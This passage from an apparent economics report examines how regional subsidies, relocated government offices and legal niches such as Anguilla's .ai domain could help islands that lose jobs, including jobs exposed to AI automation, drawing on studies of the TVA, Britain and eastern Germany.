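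Audit Scotland (2016), the public spending watchdog, concluded that Highlands and Islands Enterprise (HIE) helps the businesses it works with but that its contribution to national economic targets is unclear. Critics complained in The Herald, a Scottish newspaper, that some firms relied on the agency for as much as a third of their funding. The economist Ronald MacDonald, who lives on Skye, called its record over half a century a "mixed bag". This doesn't show that the agency failed. Its effect is hard to measure because its support is spread over many small projects and we can't observe how the Highlands would have done without it.

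The EU gives special help to its outermost regions, such as the Azores, Madeira and Réunion. Madeira shows why governments should check the jobs that companies report. Portugal offered low company taxes in a free zone on Madeira to firms that created jobs on the island. In December 2020 the European Commission ruled that Portugal had broken the terms. Companies had counted some jobs outside Madeira, and some part-time jobs had counted as full-time. The Commission ordered Portugal to recover the tax from companies that had not met the conditions.

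### A region that kept its factories

The largest American programme of this kind, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), began in 1933 in what was then one of the poorest parts of the country. The federal agency built dams, roads and a 650-mile canal, and sold cheap electricity to attract factories. Between 1950 and 1955 its subsidy from the government was worth about 10% of the average household's income. From 1959 the TVA had to fund itself, and federal support soon dwindled.

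Congress considered six authorities similar to the Tennessee Valley Authority but never approved them, so Kline and Moretti (2013), in *Local Economic Development, Agglomeration Economies, and the Big Push*, compared the Tennessee Valley with the counties those authorities would have covered. While the funding lasted, the Tennessee Valley gained jobs in farming and manufacturing. After it stopped, the added farm jobs disappeared, but manufacturing employment grew faster than in the comparison counties for another 40 years.

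Factories apparently became more productive as others opened nearby, so the industry no longer needed the subsidy. Farms did not become more productive when there were more farms around them. This suggests that a subsidy on an island is more likely to have lasting effects if it builds a group of firms that share suppliers and skilled workers. A single subsidised call centre serving an American bank has little to keep it there once the subsidy ends.

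Kline and Moretti put the long-run benefits at US$23.8 billion and the costs at US$17.3 billion. The net benefit came entirely from the dams and roads, which raised manufacturing productivity. Tennessee also gained from clustering, but other regions lost as much, so clustering brought no national gain. They warn that the programme's success probably depended on conditions in the 1930s. A region that already has power and paved roads would gain less from more of them.

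### Grants to firms in Britain and eastern Germany

Most weak regions get grants for private firms rather than public works such as dams. For decades, Britain's main scheme was Regional Selective Assistance, which paid part of the cost of investment projects in areas with low incomes and high unemployment. What Works Growth describes two conditions that probably helped. Firms had to pay 65% of the cost themselves, and they had to sell mainly to national or international markets, so a grant to one firm was less likely to take customers from a local rival.

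EU rules determined which areas qualified for subsidies and the maximum rate in each, and the rules changed from time to time for reasons unrelated to any one town. Criscuolo, Martin and colleagues (2019), in *Some Causal Effects of an Industrial Policy*, used these changes to estimate that raising the maximum subsidy by 10 percentage points increased manufacturing employment by about 10%. The whole gain came from small firms, as large companies took the money without expanding. Productivity did not rise in either group.

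*The Causal Effects of an Industrial Policy*, an early draft from 2012 by Criscuolo, Martin and colleagues, estimated a cost of only US$6,300 per job and found that the new jobs mainly reduced unemployment and did not come from neighbouring areas. That is much lower than HIE's £47,000, partly because HIE divides all its approved investment by the jobs its clients expect, while the draft estimates the extra jobs in an area.

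After reunification, Germany paid manufacturers in the east up to half the cost of their investments. Sebastian Siegloch, Nils Wehrhöfer and Tobias Etzel found that each percentage-point cut in the maximum subsidy rates reduced manufacturing employment by about 1%, much as in Britain. Local industries that had never received the subsidy also lost jobs. As in Norway, employment still depended on the subsidy many years after it began.

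The British finding on firm size is encouraging for islands, where most firms are small. But the employer an island most wants to attract after a closure is often a large foreign company, and companies of that kind took the British grants without hiring more people.

### Moving government offices

Governments can also move their own jobs to other regions. After a review by Michael Lyons in 2004, the British government moved thousands of civil servants out of London and the south-east. Giulia Faggio found that every ten jobs moved to a neighbourhood brought about 11 more in private services nearby, such as cafés and cleaning firms, but none in manufacturing. The effect was concentrated close to the new offices, so some businesses that opened there may have taken customers from others a few streets away.

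Sascha Becker, Stephan Heblich and Daniel Sturm studied a much bigger move, West Germany's choice of Bonn, a modest university town, as its seat of government after the Second World War. Each public job there removed about 0.2 jobs in industry, since a growing government pushes up wages and rents for factories, and added just over one job in the rest of the private sector. These effects are several times the average of 0.25 private jobs per public job in the earlier review of multipliers.

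Both studies looked at well-connected places where a new office could buy its lunches and supplies locally. On an island, more of that spending would go elsewhere, but even a small office would matter. Moving 100 posts to an island with 10,000 jobs adds 1% to employment before counting any local spending. If the staff move with the office, the island gains school pupils and shop customers, but a laid-off call-centre worker gets one of the jobs only when somebody leaves.

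Relocated government jobs last as long as the government chooses, so they are safer than jobs that depend on a contract with a foreign client. But much of the work that governments can move easily is clerical, which is among the work AI does best. To protect the jobs, a ministry that moves its benefits office to a remote town would have to promise to keep staff there even after software could process the claims. Independent island states can use this policy only if another government or an international body sends them an office.

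### Niches built through law or luck

Small places with their own laws can also sell something that larger countries do not offer. The three examples in the table have all brought in money from outside, but they depend on decisions made elsewhere.

| Niche | Jobs | Public revenue | What could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call centres in Jamaica | About 40,000 | Little from company profits, some from wages | Cheaper rivals, AI, American law |
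| Online gambling in Malta | More than 10,000, most held by foreigners | Substantial, from licences and taxes | Rulings by other EU countries and courts |
| The .ai internet domain in Anguilla | Very few | EC$105.5 million (US$39 million) in 2024 | A change in fashion, or in what web addresses are worth |

Jamaica taxes the profits of companies in its special economic zones at 12.5%, half the ordinary rate of 25%, and exempts them from most import duties. The main local benefit is therefore wages, which have shrunk with the industry. It is hard to tell how many call centres came for the tax rate, because Jamaica also offered English-speaking workers close to Florida. Competing countries can match a tax rate within a year, so a low rate does little to keep a company whose clients want cheaper labour or software.

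Malta came closest to getting both jobs and revenue. It began licensing online gambling companies in 2004, ahead of most of the EU, and the industry grew to roughly a tenth of the economy. Much of the industry's income comes from customers in countries with their own gambling laws. Courts in Austria and Germany have ordered companies with Maltese licences to refund players' losses, and a 2023 law lets Malta's courts refuse to enforce such rulings. The European Commission began legal proceedings against Malta over that law in June 2025. The jobs are also exposed to AI, because many workers in the industry answer customers' messages or check accounts for fraud.

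Anguilla, which has about 16,000 people, was lucky that its two-letter internet code, .ai, is also the abbreviation for artificial intelligence. The number of .ai addresses rose from fewer than 50,000 in 2020 to more than 850,000 in 2025, according to the BBC. In 2024 they brought in about 23% of the government's revenue, or roughly US$2,400 per resident, which is more than Alaska usually pays each resident from its oil fund. The government then forecast revenue from .ai addresses of EC$132 million for 2025 and EC$138 million for 2026.

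Hardly anyone in Anguilla works in the .ai domain business, since an American company, Identity Digital, now runs the technical side. A hotel cleaner benefits only through how the government uses the money, such as for lower taxes or better clinics. But this income has an unusual advantage in an AI shock, because it should rise as AI companies multiply, which is when office jobs elsewhere in the Caribbean would be most at risk. If Anguilla used it all for everyday spending, the island would depend on continued demand for .ai addresses. Saving part of it, as Alaska did with its oil money, would leave the island with some money if that demand fell.

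Other islands cannot copy Anguilla's luck, and niches created by law have a mixed record. Saipan's garment industry also depended on a legal privilege and did not last long after losing that privilege.

### Help the place or help the people?

Many economists would rather spend the money on displaced workers wherever they live. Kline and Moretti quote a review by Edward Glaeser and Joshua Gottlieb, which concludes that a government's spatial policy is "as likely to reduce as to increase welfare". Their own results for Tennessee help explain why. If 1% more employment raises a place's productivity by 0.22%, the German estimate, and a subsidy moves 100 jobs from a city with one million jobs to an island with 10,000, the island's productivity gain is about equal to the city's loss, assuming output per worker is similar in both places.

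The island's employment rises by 1%, which raises its productivity by 0.22% and adds the output of 22 workers. The city's employment falls by 0.01%, which lowers its productivity by 0.0022% and, across a million workers, also loses the output of 22 workers. If workers produce about the same in both places, the country has gained nothing from clustering and has paid for the subsidy.

Help for a place can also miss the people who need it, just as the job growth that followed the China shock mostly went to people other than former factory workers. Finnmark's lower income tax benefits well-paid engineers as well as people looking for work. And if the young gain as much from leaving as the Icelandic evidence suggests, a subsidy that persuades them to stay may leave them much worse off. Help tied to the worker, such as wage insurance, avoids these problems.

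The best argument for helping places is that most displaced workers stay where they are, as they did in remote Norway. A new job on an island with high unemployment may go to someone who would otherwise be out of work, while the same job in a busy city would probably go to someone who already had one. The example of the 100 jobs omits this difference because everybody in it works in one place or the other.

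Glaeser has moved some way towards this view. He argued in 2018, with Benjamin Austin and Lawrence Summers, that the United States should subsidise employment more generously in places where many people are out of work, because a subsidy there brings more people into jobs. Siegloch and his colleagues reached a similar conclusion from evidence in eastern Germany, where grants to firms were about as efficient as cash payments to poor households and did more to narrow the gap between regions.

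The two sides therefore disagree most about how many local people would be out of work without the subsidy, which varies by place. The case for helping places fits Norway's remote regions in 2004 well, but it fits Finnmark today badly because employers there cannot find enough workers. An island that has just lost 750 call-centre jobs would resemble Norway's remote regions in 2004, though it might come to resemble Finnmark today if enough people emigrated.

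Barreto and colleagues recommend combining the two kinds of help because each reaches different people. Wage insurance can help laid-off agents move into existing vacancies, but school-leavers who had expected to join the call centre need an employer to arrive or expand. A payroll subsidy or a relocated office might create those jobs, but Norway's experience suggests the government should budget for the subsidy as a permanent cost.
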